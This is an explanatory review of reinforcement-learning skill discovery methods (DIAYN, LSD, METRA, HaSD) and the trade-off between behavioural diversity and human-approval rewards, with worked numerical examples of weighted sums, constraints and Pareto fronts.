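# The trade-off between behavioural diversity and alignment in reinforcement learning objectives

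## Behavioural variety, human approval and the reward that combines them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns states into actions, to maximise the total reward. Usually an engineer writes the reward for one task, such as running forward. Skill discovery instead uses a diversity reward, which rewards the agent for learning many behaviours that differ from one another, whatever the task. People reject some of these behaviours, so several research groups have added a second reward, the alignment reward, to represent human approval. In this work, "alignment" means only agreement with what people approve of, as measured in each study.

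*Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple case of the conflict. When rewarded for variety alone, a simulated cheetah robot learns to roll in every direction, and in camera-based tests one leading method produced flips in most episodes. A user would want the robot to run upright, because flipping could damage a real machine. The rolling was not a training failure, since it takes the cheetah to new places about as well as running does and the reward contained no term for posture.

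Skills can be unwanted without being dangerous. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) gives the example of football, where sleeping and painting are distinct from running and kicking but not useful for playing the game.

### What a skill is, and why anyone wants many

An ordinary policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of action a in state s. A skill-discovery agent's policy, π(a|s,z), has an extra input, z, which the training program draws at random at the start of each episode and holds fixed until the end. One value of z might make the cheetah run forward and another might make it shuffle backward, and each of these behaviours is a skill. The input z can be a label from a short list or a direction in a space of two or more dimensions.

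Skills that an agent learns without a task can help it learn a later task faster. In *Diversity is All You Need*, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) took the skill that scored best on a benchmark task and continued training it with the task's reward. On a simulated cheetah, one-legged hopper and four-legged ant, the pretrained policy learned faster than one that started from random weights. The comparison left out the training needed to discover the skills, on the assumption that it is negligible or spread over many tasks. A separate controller can also switch between finished skills as a task requires. Varied skills help with exploration too, because an agent that can already reach distant places is more likely to find the goal in a task that gives no reward until it gets there.

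Behavioural variety can help a robot recover from damage. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used a simulator to fill a map with about 13,000 gaits for a real six-legged robot, sorted by how much of the time each leg spends on the ground. After they damaged the robot, it tried a promising gait from the map, updated its predictions for similar gaits, and repeated the process until it found one that worked, typically after eight trials and about a minute. With one leg missing, it walked at a median of 0.21 metres per second, against 0.04 for a standard hand-designed gait. The gaits that still worked were largely those that made little use of the missing leg, and the researchers didn't need to know in advance which leg that would be. Because the map held only the best gait found for each pattern of leg use, the experiment supports variety among behaviours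 that already do well by some standard, but it is poor evidence for variety without such screening.

### Mutual information: skills that an observer can tell apart

DIAYN, the method of Eysenbach and colleagues, takes its name from the initials of the paper's title. It pays the agent when an observer who sees only the state could work out which skill is running. The quantity behind it is the mutual information between the state S and the skill Z:

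I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the skill before anyone looks, and H(Z|S) is the uncertainty that remains after one look at the state, so the difference is large when the state gives the skill away. Nobody can compute H(Z|S) exactly for a complicated robot. DIAYN therefore trains a second network, the discriminator, whose output q(z|s) estimates the probability that skill z produced state s. The reward at each step is

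log q(z|s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing z in the first place. Take ten equally likely skills, so that p(z) is 0.1. If the discriminator gives the correct skill a probability of 0.9, the reward is ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.2. At chance level, 0.1, the reward is zero. A state that looks like the work of some other skill, with q at 0.01, costs the agent 2.3. DIAYN also pays each skill for acting as randomly as it can. This pushes the skills apart, since a skill with erratic movements has to keep well clear of its neighbours to stay recognisable.

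The cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, to do flips and to fall over. All of these behaviours count as successes under the formula.

The formula has another weakness, which matters whatever one thinks of flips. With ten skills the reward cannot exceed ln 10, about 2.3, and an agent can reach that maximum with tiny differences between skills if the discriminator can reliably tell them apart. Ten poses a few degrees apart can score as well as journeys to ten different places, because rescaling the states does not change mutual information. Eysenbach and colleagues had reported an ant that jumped and walked in curves, but Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, found that without hand-picked features DIAYN's ant only struck poses in place. The usual remedy had been to show the discriminator only the robot's x and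 y coordinates. That gets the ant walking, but someone has to choose in advance which differences matter, and no other kind of variety earns reward.

### Distance: skills that travel far

Park, Choi and colleagues proposed a reward for distance instead, in a method with the short name LSD. It uses a learned function φ, which maps each state to a point in the same space as z, so that z acts as a direction. They derived the reward from an older mutual-information objective. Let d be the displacement in φ from the first state of an episode to the last. The older objective pays the agent for making d match z, and expanding the square splits it in two:

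−½‖z − d‖² = d·z − ½‖d‖² + a term that depends only on z

The product d·z grows with movement in the direction z, while −½‖d‖² penalises long journeys. LSD drops the penalty. On its own, though, d·z has a cheap solution, in which φ inflates its outputs while the robot stands still. LSD blocks this with a limit: φ may never place two states further apart than they really are, ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖. To earn more, the agent then has to change its state more. And since the displacement over an episode is the sum of the displacements at its steps, the agent can collect the reward one step at a time. With s' as the state that follows s, the reward is

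(φ(s') − φ(s))·z

*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) kept this reward but changed the distance measure. Straight-line distance between two camera images means very little, so METRA uses the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to the other. Successive states are one step apart, so the limit becomes ‖φ(s') − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1.

Suppose z is (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length 1, and one step moves φ from (2.0, 1.0) to (2.8, 1.0). The change is (0.8, 0), whose length of 0.8 is within the limit, and the reward is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.48. A step of full length along z would give the maximum reward, 1, and one in the opposite direction would give −1. Without discounting of later rewards, the total over 200 steps cannot exceed 200, and a path that ends where it began has a total reward of 0, however much φ changed along the way.

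With this reward, METRA learned varied locomotion from camera images on a simulated quadruped and humanoid, where the earlier skill-discovery methods in the comparison failed to explore. On the ant, a two-dimensional φ came to track the robot's position on the floor, because crossing the floor takes more steps than changing a pose. A similar φ for the cheetah would capture its position but very little about how it moves.

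METRA enforces the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that rises while φ breaks the limit and falls while φ respects it. Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can a MISL Fly?* that METRA uses a single multiplier for all transitions, so the limit applies to the average squared change and individual steps can exceed 1. They also argue that the two diversity rewards are more similar than they appear. On their analysis, METRA's training of φ approximately maximises a lower bound on mutual information, and its reward for the policy amounts to mutual information plus an exploration bonus. A simpler method they based on this analysis performed comparably to METRA on six control tasks. If they are right, METRA's advantage over DIAYN comes more from the exploration bonus and the form of φ than from any move away from mutual information.

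### Learning approval from comparisons

Neither diversity reward contains a preference for upright running, so it has to come from somewhere else. An engineer can write a rule against flipping, but many things that people can recognise are hard to put into a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people compare behaviours instead. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, declares a tie or declines to compare them. A reward model, which is a network that scores each step, then learns to predict the answers. The link between scores and answers is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians published in 1952:

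P(clip 1 beats clip 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the total scores of the two clips. Only their difference affects the result, much as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts who will win.

Suppose the model gives a clip of the cheetah running a total of 2.0 and a clip of it rolling 0.5. The exponentials of these totals are 7.39 and 1.65, so the predicted chance that a person prefers running is 7.39 / 9.04, or about 0.82. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. This loss is 0.20 if the person chose running and 1.70 if they chose rolling, so a surprising answer moves the scores much more than an expected one. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the prediction to 0.79 and keeps it below 0.95 for any pair of clips.

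Most of the tasks needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human comparisons, with feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. *PrefMoE* (2026), a method for learning rewards from inconsistent annotators, still starts from the same formula. The formula has no independent standard for good behaviour, so the quality of an alignment reward depends on the answers people give. For example, Christiano and colleagues taught the agent to do a backflip in about an hour because that was what the person wanted.

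The learned reward also has no natural zero. Adding the same constant at every step does not change any comparison between clips of equal length, so Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a fixed spread. The choice of scale matters once a second reward is added.

### Adding the two rewards

Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, combine the pieces in the most direct way. Their method, HaSD, trains the policy on

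α × alignment reward + diversity reward

with an alignment reward from comparisons and LSD's reward for diversity. The number α is the alignment weight, and a variant of the method lets a user adjust it after training.

Suppose a rolling step scores 0.9 for diversity and −0.5 for approval, while a running step scores 0.6 and 0.3. At α = 0, rolling gives the cheetah the higher reward. The rewards are equal at α = 0.375, and at α = 1 running gives 0.9 and rolling 0.4. Halving every approval score doubles the break-even point to 0.75, even though people's preferences haven't changed. An alignment weight of 1 can therefore have a strong effect in one study and a weak effect in another, and comparisons between weights mean little unless they are made within one study and on one scale.

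The symbol α can also cause confusion because other papers use it for different quantities. DOMiNO, which trains a set of different policies that must all meet a minimum performance level, uses α for that level. Yang and colleagues use it for the fraction of the diversity reward that their method keeps in undesirable states. A higher α therefore puts more emphasis on approval in HaSD but less in the method of Yang and colleagues, where α = 1 turns the guidance off. DIAYN also has an α, a factor of 0.1 on the bonus for random action. From here on, each quantity has its own symbol.

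| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Written as α by |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | Alignment weight | Multiplies the alignment reward before the two rewards are added | Hussonnois and colleagues |
| ρ | Near-optimality ratio | Share of the best attainable reward that every policy in a set must reach | DOMiNO |
| κ | Leftover factor | Fraction of the diversity reward still paid in undesirable states | Yang and colleagues |

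### Measuring variety and approval

Coverage is the usual measure of variety. The experimenter lays a grid over the positions that the robot can occupy and counts the cells that its skills visit. The number of skills and the cell size vary between studies. For METRA, Park, Rybkin and Levine ran 48 randomly drawn skills and counted cells one unit wide. For HaSD, Hussonnois and colleagues drew 2,000 skills in a two-dimensional navigation room and used cells of 0.1. Some counts also include every path taken during training, and so include places that the agent reached once and may be unable to reach again. Coverage of positions also doesn't measure how the robot moves. In one comparison by Yang and colleagues, four methods had similar coverage, but three of them flipped the cheetah in a third or more of episodes and the fourth seldom did.

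Mean alignment is the average approval score over a set of skills. In simulation, experimenters often compute this score with a formula they wrote, then use the same formula in place of a person to answer the comparison questions. An average can also hide the skill that matters most. Ten skills that each score 0.9 have the same mean as nine that score 1 and one that scores 0, but an owner worried about damage would not consider the two sets equal.

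Researchers look at both measures together by plotting each trained set of skills as a point. For example, four sets might have (alignment, coverage) scores of (0.3, 0.9) for A, (0.8, 0.7) for B, (0.9, 0.4) for C and (0.7, 0.6) for D. One point dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. B dominates D, but no point dominates A, B or C. These three form the Pareto front, along which any gain in one measure comes with a loss in the other. A published front is always approximate because it includes only skill sets that the experimenters managed to train.

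Hypervolume summarises a front as a single number. With two measures, it is the area that the front's points dominate above a chosen reference point. With the reference at (0, 0), A, B and C together cover 0.66. D adds nothing to this area, and without B it would drop to 0.51. Hussonnois and colleagues use hypervolume to compare sets of solutions that they trained with different amounts of feedback.

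The experimenter chooses the reference point, and this choice affects how much the extremes count. Moving the point to (0.2, 0.2) leaves B's contribution at 0.15 but cuts A's from 0.06 to 0.02. *Hyperparameter Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an alternative, expected utility, which needs no reference point. It is the average score across many hypothetical users, each of whom has their own weights for the two measures and picks the point on the front that scores best under those weights. This assumes that a weighted sum can represent every user's preferences, but no weights can represent those of an owner who will not accept any flipping at all.

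## Theory: why seeking variety leads to behaviour people reject

A diversity reward can conflict with human approval through four independent mechanisms, so removing one can leave the others in place. For instance, even a perfectly accurate approval model leaves the agent with fewer behaviours to choose from.

### A limit leaves fewer behaviours to choose from

If a robot is barred from learning any set of skills that contains a flip, the most varied set it can still learn is no more varied than the best it could learn before, because every remaining set was already available.

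Suppose a robot can go to any of three places and stay there, and we ignore its travel time. Three skills, one per place, give the maximum mutual information of ln 3, about 1.10. If people forbid one of the places because it is a busy road, the maximum drops to ln 2, about 0.69, however the robot is trained.

*Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that makes the size of the permitted set of policies adjustable. The method first trains one policy on the task reward alone. Each later policy is trained to differ as much as possible from the earlier ones while earning at least a fraction ρ (the near-optimality ratio) of the first policy's reward. Lowering ρ permits more policies, which generally allows a more varied set. If rewards are never negative, every policy qualifies at ρ = 0.

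The argument is valid, but it doesn't show that a limit must reduce variety, since the most varied set of behaviours may already be permitted. It also applies only to the best attainable set, which training seldom finds, so a limit may still lead an imperfect learner to more variety than it would have found without one.

### The reward measures difference, whatever the difference is

Mutual information does not depend on the scale of the states, and it is also unchanged by any invertible relabelling of them, as Park, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*. An engineer could re-encode the state so that a broken leg counts as a tiny change or an enormous one, and the reward computed with a perfect discriminator would stay the same.

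Mutual information can also fail to detect damage altogether. Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, imagine a robot arm that knocks over the same cup of coffee in every skill. Because the cup ends up on its side whichever skill is running, its state gives no information about the skill, and a penalty on that information is zero. They use this example to criticise DUSDi, an earlier method that relies on such a penalty to stop skills from disturbing things they aren't meant to affect. In their gridworld with delicate plants, DUSDi's skills collected resources but destroyed nearby plants.

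Rewarding distance causes a different problem, because straight-line distance treats all dimensions of the state equally. A robot arm beside a movable object can therefore earn a large reward by waving its gripper about. Arms trained with LSD and DIAYN learned to do this and ignored the object. Park, Lee and colleagues replaced straight-line distance with a distance that is larger for transitions the current skills rarely produce, and the arm learned to push the object without being instructed to. Rarity is a better guide to interesting behaviour than straight-line distance, but rewarding it can also encourage collisions when they are rare.

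These rewards also favour extremes. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, describe each policy by the share of time it spends in each state. All the achievable distributions together form a solid with flat faces and corners. Mutual information equals the average divergence between each skill's distribution and the average over all skills:

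I(S;Z) = average over z of KL( p(s|z) ‖ p(s) )

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Maximising the average KL divergence from the centre puts skills only at corners, all equally far from it. In the three-place example, the corners are the policies that spend the whole episode in one place. A policy that divides its time equally among the three places is at the centre and adds nothing to the average, while a skill that stands in the road for the whole episode adds as much as a skill that stays in either of the other places.

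Every corner is optimal for some reward function on states. This helps an agent that will later receive an unknown task, but those reward functions include ones nobody would write, such as a reward for time spent in the road. Distance rewards push skills outwards in much the same way. In Hussonnois and colleagues' navigation room, for example, LSD's skills covered the whole floor, including the hazardous areas.

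### Rejected behaviours can outnumber approved ones

A humanoid can deliver a glass of water in its hand, but also on its back or in many other awkward ways. Hussonnois and colleagues compare searching for desirable skills among so many possibilities, without an alignment signal, to looking for a needle in a haystack. A simplified model shows how much the number of possible skills alone can affect the search.

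Let x stand for one complete behaviour, r(x) for its approval score and π(x) for the probability that the agent produces it. The agent maximises

α·E[r] + H(π)

where E[r] is the average approval score, H(π) is the entropy of the agent's choice, and α is the alignment weight. The probabilities have to sum to 1. A Lagrange multiplier μ takes care of that condition, and setting the derivative for each behaviour to zero gives

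α·r(x) − ln π(x) − 1 − μ = 0

so that

π(x) ∝ exp(α·r(x))

Because entropy is concave, this is the only maximum. A gap of 1 in approval changes the relative probability of two behaviours by a factor of e^α. (Training a language model with a KL penalty leads to a similar formula, with an earlier version of the model in place of the uniform starting point.)

Take 100 approved behaviours with r = 0 and 900 rejected ones with r = −1. The rejected share is

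900·e^(−α) / (100 + 900·e^(−α))

At α = 0, the agent picks actions uniformly and people reject 90% of them. They reject about 55% at α = 2, 5.7% at α = 5 and 0.04% at α = 10.

To hold the rejected share at some fixed level p, solve for α:

α = ln(rejected ÷ approved) + ln((1 − p) ÷ p)

For p = 1%, the weight is 2.2 + 4.6, or about 6.8. With 900,000 rejected behaviours instead of 900, it is about 13.7. The weight grows logarithmically with the number of rejected behaviours, so this thousandfold increase only doubles it.

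It is less reassuring for long behaviours, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. Suppose each of 200 steps offers ten actions, only one of which people approve. Rejected sequences then outnumber the approved one by about 10²⁰⁰ to 1. If the approval score subtracts one point from any episode containing a rejected action, keeping such episodes to 1% requires a weight of about 465. If it subtracts a point for each rejected action, a weight of about 12 is enough, because the possible total penalty then also grows with the length of the episode.

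These figures may not carry over to skill discovery, because the model has no states, distances or separate skills. Its entropy also treats two nearly identical gaits as being as different as a gait and a somersault. DIAYN does include an entropy bonus for random action, but its main term rewards skills for being recognisable. Entropy is concave, and maximising it spreads probability over all options, whereas Zahavy and colleagues prove that the recognisability term is convex in the distribution of states a skill visits. Training therefore drives skills towards extremes, and which extremes they reach can depend on where training starts.

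The geometric analysis by Eysenbach and colleagues shows that, under a mild regularity condition, maximising mutual information yields at most as many distinct skills as there are states, although the solid can have exponentially many corners. The proof assumes that each skill has its own parameters, which isn't true of real networks. A robot that can fall in 900 ways might therefore learn one of them, or none. Whether it learns a rejected behaviour depends more on how distinct that behaviour is from the rest than on how many others resemble it.

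With a distance reward, a single rejected behaviour that earns a high reward can be enough to cause problems. The response to α can also be abrupt, whereas the entropy model gives a smooth decline. In the earlier cheetah example, the gait with the higher reward switches from rolling to running at a single weight.

### Graded scores and yes-or-no limits

A high alignment weight also has a drawback, which appears when approved behaviours have slightly different scores. Suppose the 900 rejected behaviours still score −1 and 50 of the approved ones still score 0, but the other 50 approved behaviours score −0.1 because people like them a little less, though nobody objects to them.

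| α | 50 approved at 0 | 50 approved at −0.1 | 900 rejected at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 2 | 23.5% | 19.2% | 57.3% |
| 5 | 57.9% | 35.1% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.06% |
| 50 | 99.3% | 0.7% | effectively 0% |

Rejected behaviours had already fallen to 0.06% at α = 10. Raising the weight to α = 50 therefore adds almost no safety, but it makes the agent nearly stop using half of its permitted behaviours.

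Choosing the weight α carefully helps here only because the score gap between top-scoring and rejected behaviours is ten times the gap between top-scoring and slightly less liked ones. With 900,000 rejected behaviours, limiting their total probability to 1% requires an α of about 14.2. At that value, each slightly less liked behaviour is only about a quarter as likely as a top-scoring one.

A limit that allows only behaviours scoring above −0.5 keeps all 100 approved behaviours equally likely and excludes the other 900. The limit has to apply to each behaviour separately. Constraining the average score instead leads back to the exponential formula, with a Lagrange multiplier in place of α, so it doesn't protect variety among the approved behaviours. A yes-or-no score does protect it, even inside a weighted sum. In the original version of the example, every approved behaviour had the same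 score, so all 100 stayed equally likely at any weight.

Comparisons between clips produce graded scores by design. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score gap of 0.1 means that people choose the higher-scoring clip 52.5% of the time, barely more often than chance. Multiplying the gap by a weight of 50 turns that slight preference into odds of 148 to 1.

Yes-or-no scores also have drawbacks. Someone must choose the threshold, a learner far outside the permitted region gets no information about which way to move, and the score ignores differences in quality among permitted behaviours. Still, Yang and colleagues report that a two-valued score, with 1 for a desirable state and the leftover factor κ for any other, works well in practice.

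### Variety leads to states where the approval model has no data

So far we have assumed that every approval score is correct. A learned reward model is probably most accurate on behaviours similar to those people have judged, but a diversity reward pushes the agent towards behaviours unlike any it has tried.

Yang and colleagues found a failure of this kind in DoDont, a method that guides skill discovery with a classifier trained on demonstrations. The classifier had learned to use the colour of the ground to separate normal postures from flips, and it gave high scores to undesirable behaviour that was absent from its training data. With this guidance, the simulated cheetah flipped about half as often as under unguided METRA, but it kept finding flips that the classifier scored highly.

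The simplified model shows that a larger weight does not solve the problem if the approval model makes errors. In the version with 100 approved behaviours at 0, suppose the approval model misjudges nine of the 900 rejected ones. If it scores those nine 0, the rejected share cannot fall below 9/109, or 8.3%, at any weight. If it scores them +0.1, slightly above everything else, the rejected share falls to about 17% at α = 5 but rises to 93% at α = 50. A yes-or-no limit based on the same faulty scores would also admit the nine behaviours, but their share would stay at 8.3% because the limit would not favour them over the approved ones.

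Hussonnois and colleagues argue that the reward model's accuracy inherently limits alignment. They expect this problem to be worse in skill discovery because training is long and the space of behaviours is large. In their experiments, alignment fell when human feedback was scarce. They propose collecting human judgements throughout training, because nobody can write rules for hazards they haven't foreseen. This lets people label new behaviours, but only after the agent has tried them, which is harmless in a simulator but may do harm on a real machine.

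### When approval costs little or no variety

If people approve of most behaviours, banning the rest can reduce diversity only slightly. With 1,000 possible behaviours, banning 100 lowers the maximum entropy from 6.91 to 6.80 nats, while banning 900 lowers it to 4.61. The number of banned behaviours can be misleading when the reward depends on the distance between behaviours, because banning a few extreme ones may remove much of the available reward.

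Approval can also lead the agent to richer behaviour than it would find alone. Hussonnois and colleagues put five kinds of simulated robot in a room with a box and used an alignment reward for moving the box far from its starting place. With every robot, the box visited more of the room than it did under LSD alone, whose diversity reward had given the robots little reason to move the box. But the experimenters measured the box's coverage of the room, which the alignment reward favoured, so the result doesn't show whether the robots' own movements became more varied.

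Colaço Carr and colleagues report that a broader measure of variety increased when they gave each skill one variable to control, such as whether the agent has picked up a particular tool, and penalised changes to the others. A skill that picks up a hammer and changes nothing else combines well with one that picks up a wrench. They measured the share of all states the agent could reach by running skills one after another in a gridworld with four rooms and four tools. Summed over sequences of different lengths, this share rose 2.7-fold for DIAYN, 3.0-fold for LSD and 5.3-fold for VIC, an older mutual-information method.

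Most of the gain in exploration probably comes from assigning variables to skills, because DUSDi, which does this but has no direct penalty for side effects, explored about equally well. The penalty had a clearer effect on damage. Among agents trained on a task reward that left out the delicate plants, only those using penalised skills completed the task without destroying the plants. The experiments used small gridworlds and a hand-written penalty, and no human judged the agents' behaviour.

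Neither result breaks the rule that a limit cannot raise the maximum. The unguided learners had simply stopped well short of it.

### Control and creativity in open-ended learning

Open-ended search algorithms are meant to keep producing new things indefinitely, as biological evolution does. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that there is a basic tension between controlling such a search and letting it be creative.

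Ecoffet and colleagues argue that the designer's influence is indirect. The designer has an ideal objective in mind, which includes not causing harm, but can only set explicit incentives, which are a guess about what conditions will lead to something good. Agents that learn then develop incentives of their own. Evolution's explicit incentives, survival and reproduction, produced human intelligence, which humans then used to invent birth control. Ecoffet and colleagues consider this departure largely fortunate, because a society devoted to maximising reproduction would lose much of what people value. In their view, an open-ended search may do best when its agents outgrow the incentives that produced them, whereas most safety research tries to tie agents more closely to a specified objective.

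Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the dilemma with two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share every finding, including better ways to make weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and what they may share, and progress suffers badly. The comparison makes the tension clear but is not evidence of how much a given amount of control reduces creativity. The historical cases they cite are mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, while cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc and did nothing about the problem they were meant to solve. Ecoffet and colleagues concede that existing evidence cannot settle whether the tension can be resolved.

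The argument applies less strongly to skill discovery, where the designer fixes the reward formula and the robot's body and can inspect the finished skills before anyone uses them. But skill discovery still relies on a proxy, because rewarding difference is a guess about what will be useful.

Later work disagrees about how special the problem is. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) treats open-ended search as an unusually aggressive form of exploration, and expresses hope that existing methods for safe exploration and for limiting an agent's impact will also work for it. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic. In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, they describe a trade-off between speed, novelty and safety in which improving any two necessarily degrades the third.

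In the formal part of their argument, Sheth and colleagues call a system novel if an observer who stops learning at some point will always face later outputs that are harder to predict. An approval model that nobody updates is such an observer, so the definition fits the fourth mechanism well. But unpredictable outputs can be harmless, as when a robot keeps surprising people with new, safe gaits. Sheth and colleagues note that misalignment doesn't follow from their definition of open-endedness alone. Their main example of the trade-off, the software agent OpenClaw, is better evidence about rapid growth than about novelty. Its registry of add-on skills passed 5,400 entries within 60 days of launch, while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities.

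They also answer the objection that safety limits may be ineffective or may stifle what makes these systems valuable. They reply that they want developers to state their chosen balance and restrict exploration more where failures could be severe, not to restrict open-ended research broadly. One of their suggestions is to keep exploration within a small distance of behaviours already known to be safe. This would address the fourth mechanism directly, but with a loss determined by the first.

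Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a benchmark, selective discovery, that could provide quantitative evidence on the dispute. In its simplest form, an algorithm must find as many new policies as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. This is much stricter than requiring only that people approve of the finished skills, because an agent can meet that requirement after crashing thousands of times in training.

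## Theory: weighted sums, constraints and what each can select

A ban on crashing is a constraint, a condition that behaviour must meet no matter how much breaking it would improve the objective. HaSD instead maximises a weighted sum of approval and variety, so a crash can raise the total if it adds enough variety. The two designs can lead to different skills even with the same robot and rewards.

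### Six ways to combine two rewards

Here, r_align is the alignment reward at one step and r_div is the diversity reward. Several of the papers discussed here use a task reward, such as walking speed, in place of r_align. The mathematics is the same, but a high walking speed doesn't show that people approve of how the agent walks.

| Method | Reward that the policy maximises | What someone has to choose |
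|---|---|---|
| Fixed weighted sum | α·r_align + r_div | The weight α |
| Scheduled weight | α(t)·r_align + r_div, where α(t) changes during training | The values of α and when they change |
| Weight as an input | α·r_align + r_div, with α varied in training and shown to the policy | A range for training, then one α at run time |
| Constraint with a Lagrange multiplier | λ·r_align + r_div, where training adjusts λ | The limit c and a step size η |
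| Threshold switching | r_align + b·r_div while a skill meets the limit, r_align alone while it doesn't | The limit c and a weight b |
| Desirability score | g(s)·r_div | The score g(s) of each state |

A scheduled weight has the same best solution as a fixed weight equal to its final value. The schedule can still affect the result, because training may settle on a local optimum that depends on the policy at the time the weight changed. *Learning Diverse Skills for Local Navigation under Multi-constraint Optimality* (Cheng, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple schedule called a warm start. A four-legged robot first learns all its skills from the task rewards alone, and the diversity reward takes effect only after they reach near-expert level.

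When the policy takes the weight as an input, it becomes π(a|s,z,α), and one network learns the behaviours for a range of weights. HaSD's adjustable variant also allows α to be chosen after training. This avoids retraining, but at each setting the policy still maximises an ordinary weighted sum.

Threshold switching comes from a method called SMERL, which *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues, 2022) compares with its own method. In the earlier cheetah example, rolling scored 0.9 for diversity and −0.5 for approval, and running scored 0.6 and 0.3. While the cheetah breaks the limit, SMERL rewards only approval, so running gets the higher reward. Once the cheetah meets the limit, SMERL rewards diversity again. If b is above 2.67, rolling then gets the higher reward, and the cheetah may switch back and forth between the two gaits. With a smaller b, running gets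 the higher reward on both sides of the limit, as it would under a fixed weight.

A variant called Reverse SMERL always gives the reward b·r_div and adds r_align only while the skill breaks the limit. When b is above 2.67, r_align is too small to make running worthwhile, so the cheetah keeps rolling. Switching rewards this way therefore still requires choosing a weight.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *DGPO*, use two thresholds, one for variety and one for task performance, to decide what earns reward. When the skills fall short of both, only variety earns reward. Putting variety first does no harm in the video games they used. If human approval replaced the game score, an agent whose skills were all bad and all alike would earn reward only for making them different.

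A desirability score multiplies the diversity reward, so unlike a term in a weighted sum, it gives no reward for a desirable state by itself. Yang and colleagues use a score of 1 in desirable states and κ in undesirable ones. Rolling then receives 0.9κ and running receives 0.6, so running has the higher reward when κ is below two-thirds. When the diversity reward is negative, the formula oddly penalises mistakes less in undesirable states. If κ is 0.1, a METRA step in exactly the wrong direction receives −1 in a desirable state but only −0.1 in an undesirable one.

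### How a Lagrange multiplier changes during training

A constrained problem asks for the most variety among policies whose average alignment reward, V, is at least c. The usual method is to maximise

average diversity reward + λ·(V − c)

and to adjust λ along the way. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use the update

new λ = max(0, λ + η·(c − V))

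with V estimated from a recent stretch of experience. Taking the maximum with zero means that the agent never earns reward for low alignment.

Suppose c = 0.5, η = 0.5 and λ starts at 1. The skills first average 0.2, which is 0.3 below the limit, so λ rises by 0.15 to 1.15. The agent trains on the new sum and the average reaches 0.4, so λ rises by another 0.05 to 1.20. After more training the average is 0.7, which is 0.2 above the limit, so λ falls by 0.10 to 1.10 and variety regains some weight relative to the constraint.

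The multiplier has the same role as α, but training sets its value. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) extends this idea by setting the ordinary reward to zero and writing everything the robot should do as a constraint, which leaves no weights to tune by hand.

In their 2021 paper, Zahavy and colleagues keep the combined reward within fixed bounds by passing λ through a sigmoid function σ, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The policy then maximises

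σ(λ)·r_align + (1 − σ(λ))·r_div

At σ = 0.9, alignment has nine times the weight of diversity. The sigmoid is nearly flat at its ends, with a slope of 0.0099 at σ = 0.99 against 0.25 at σ = 0.5. A policy that breaks the limit for many updates early in training can push λ into the flat part, where σ changes very slowly. The method therefore includes an entropy term that pulls σ back towards the middle.

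### Three skill sets and what selects them

Suppose training can produce three sets of skills, with (alignment, diversity) scores of (1.0, 0.0) for A, (0.6, 0.3) for B and (0.0, 1.0) for C. These are not the sets from the earlier Pareto front example. Let the weight on alignment be w and the weight on diversity be 1 − w, which is equivalent to setting α = w/(1 − w).

| w | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Selected |
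|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.80 | C |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.60 | C |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | A and C tie |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.40 | A |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.20 | A |

No weight selects B, because B beats A only when w is below 0.43 and beats C only when w is above 0.54. As w passes 0.5, the choice switches from C, which has no alignment, to A, which has no variety.

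B is on the Pareto front, since neither A nor C dominates it, but it lies below the straight line from A to C, which passes through (0.6, 0.4). Maximising a weighted sum is like sliding a tilted ruler in from the top right of the plot until it touches a point. The weights set the tilt, and at every tilt the ruler touches A or C before B.

If B's diversity were 0.45, B would lie just above the line, and a weighted sum could select it, but only with w between about 0.48 and 0.53. An engineer who tried weights in steps of 0.2 would miss it.

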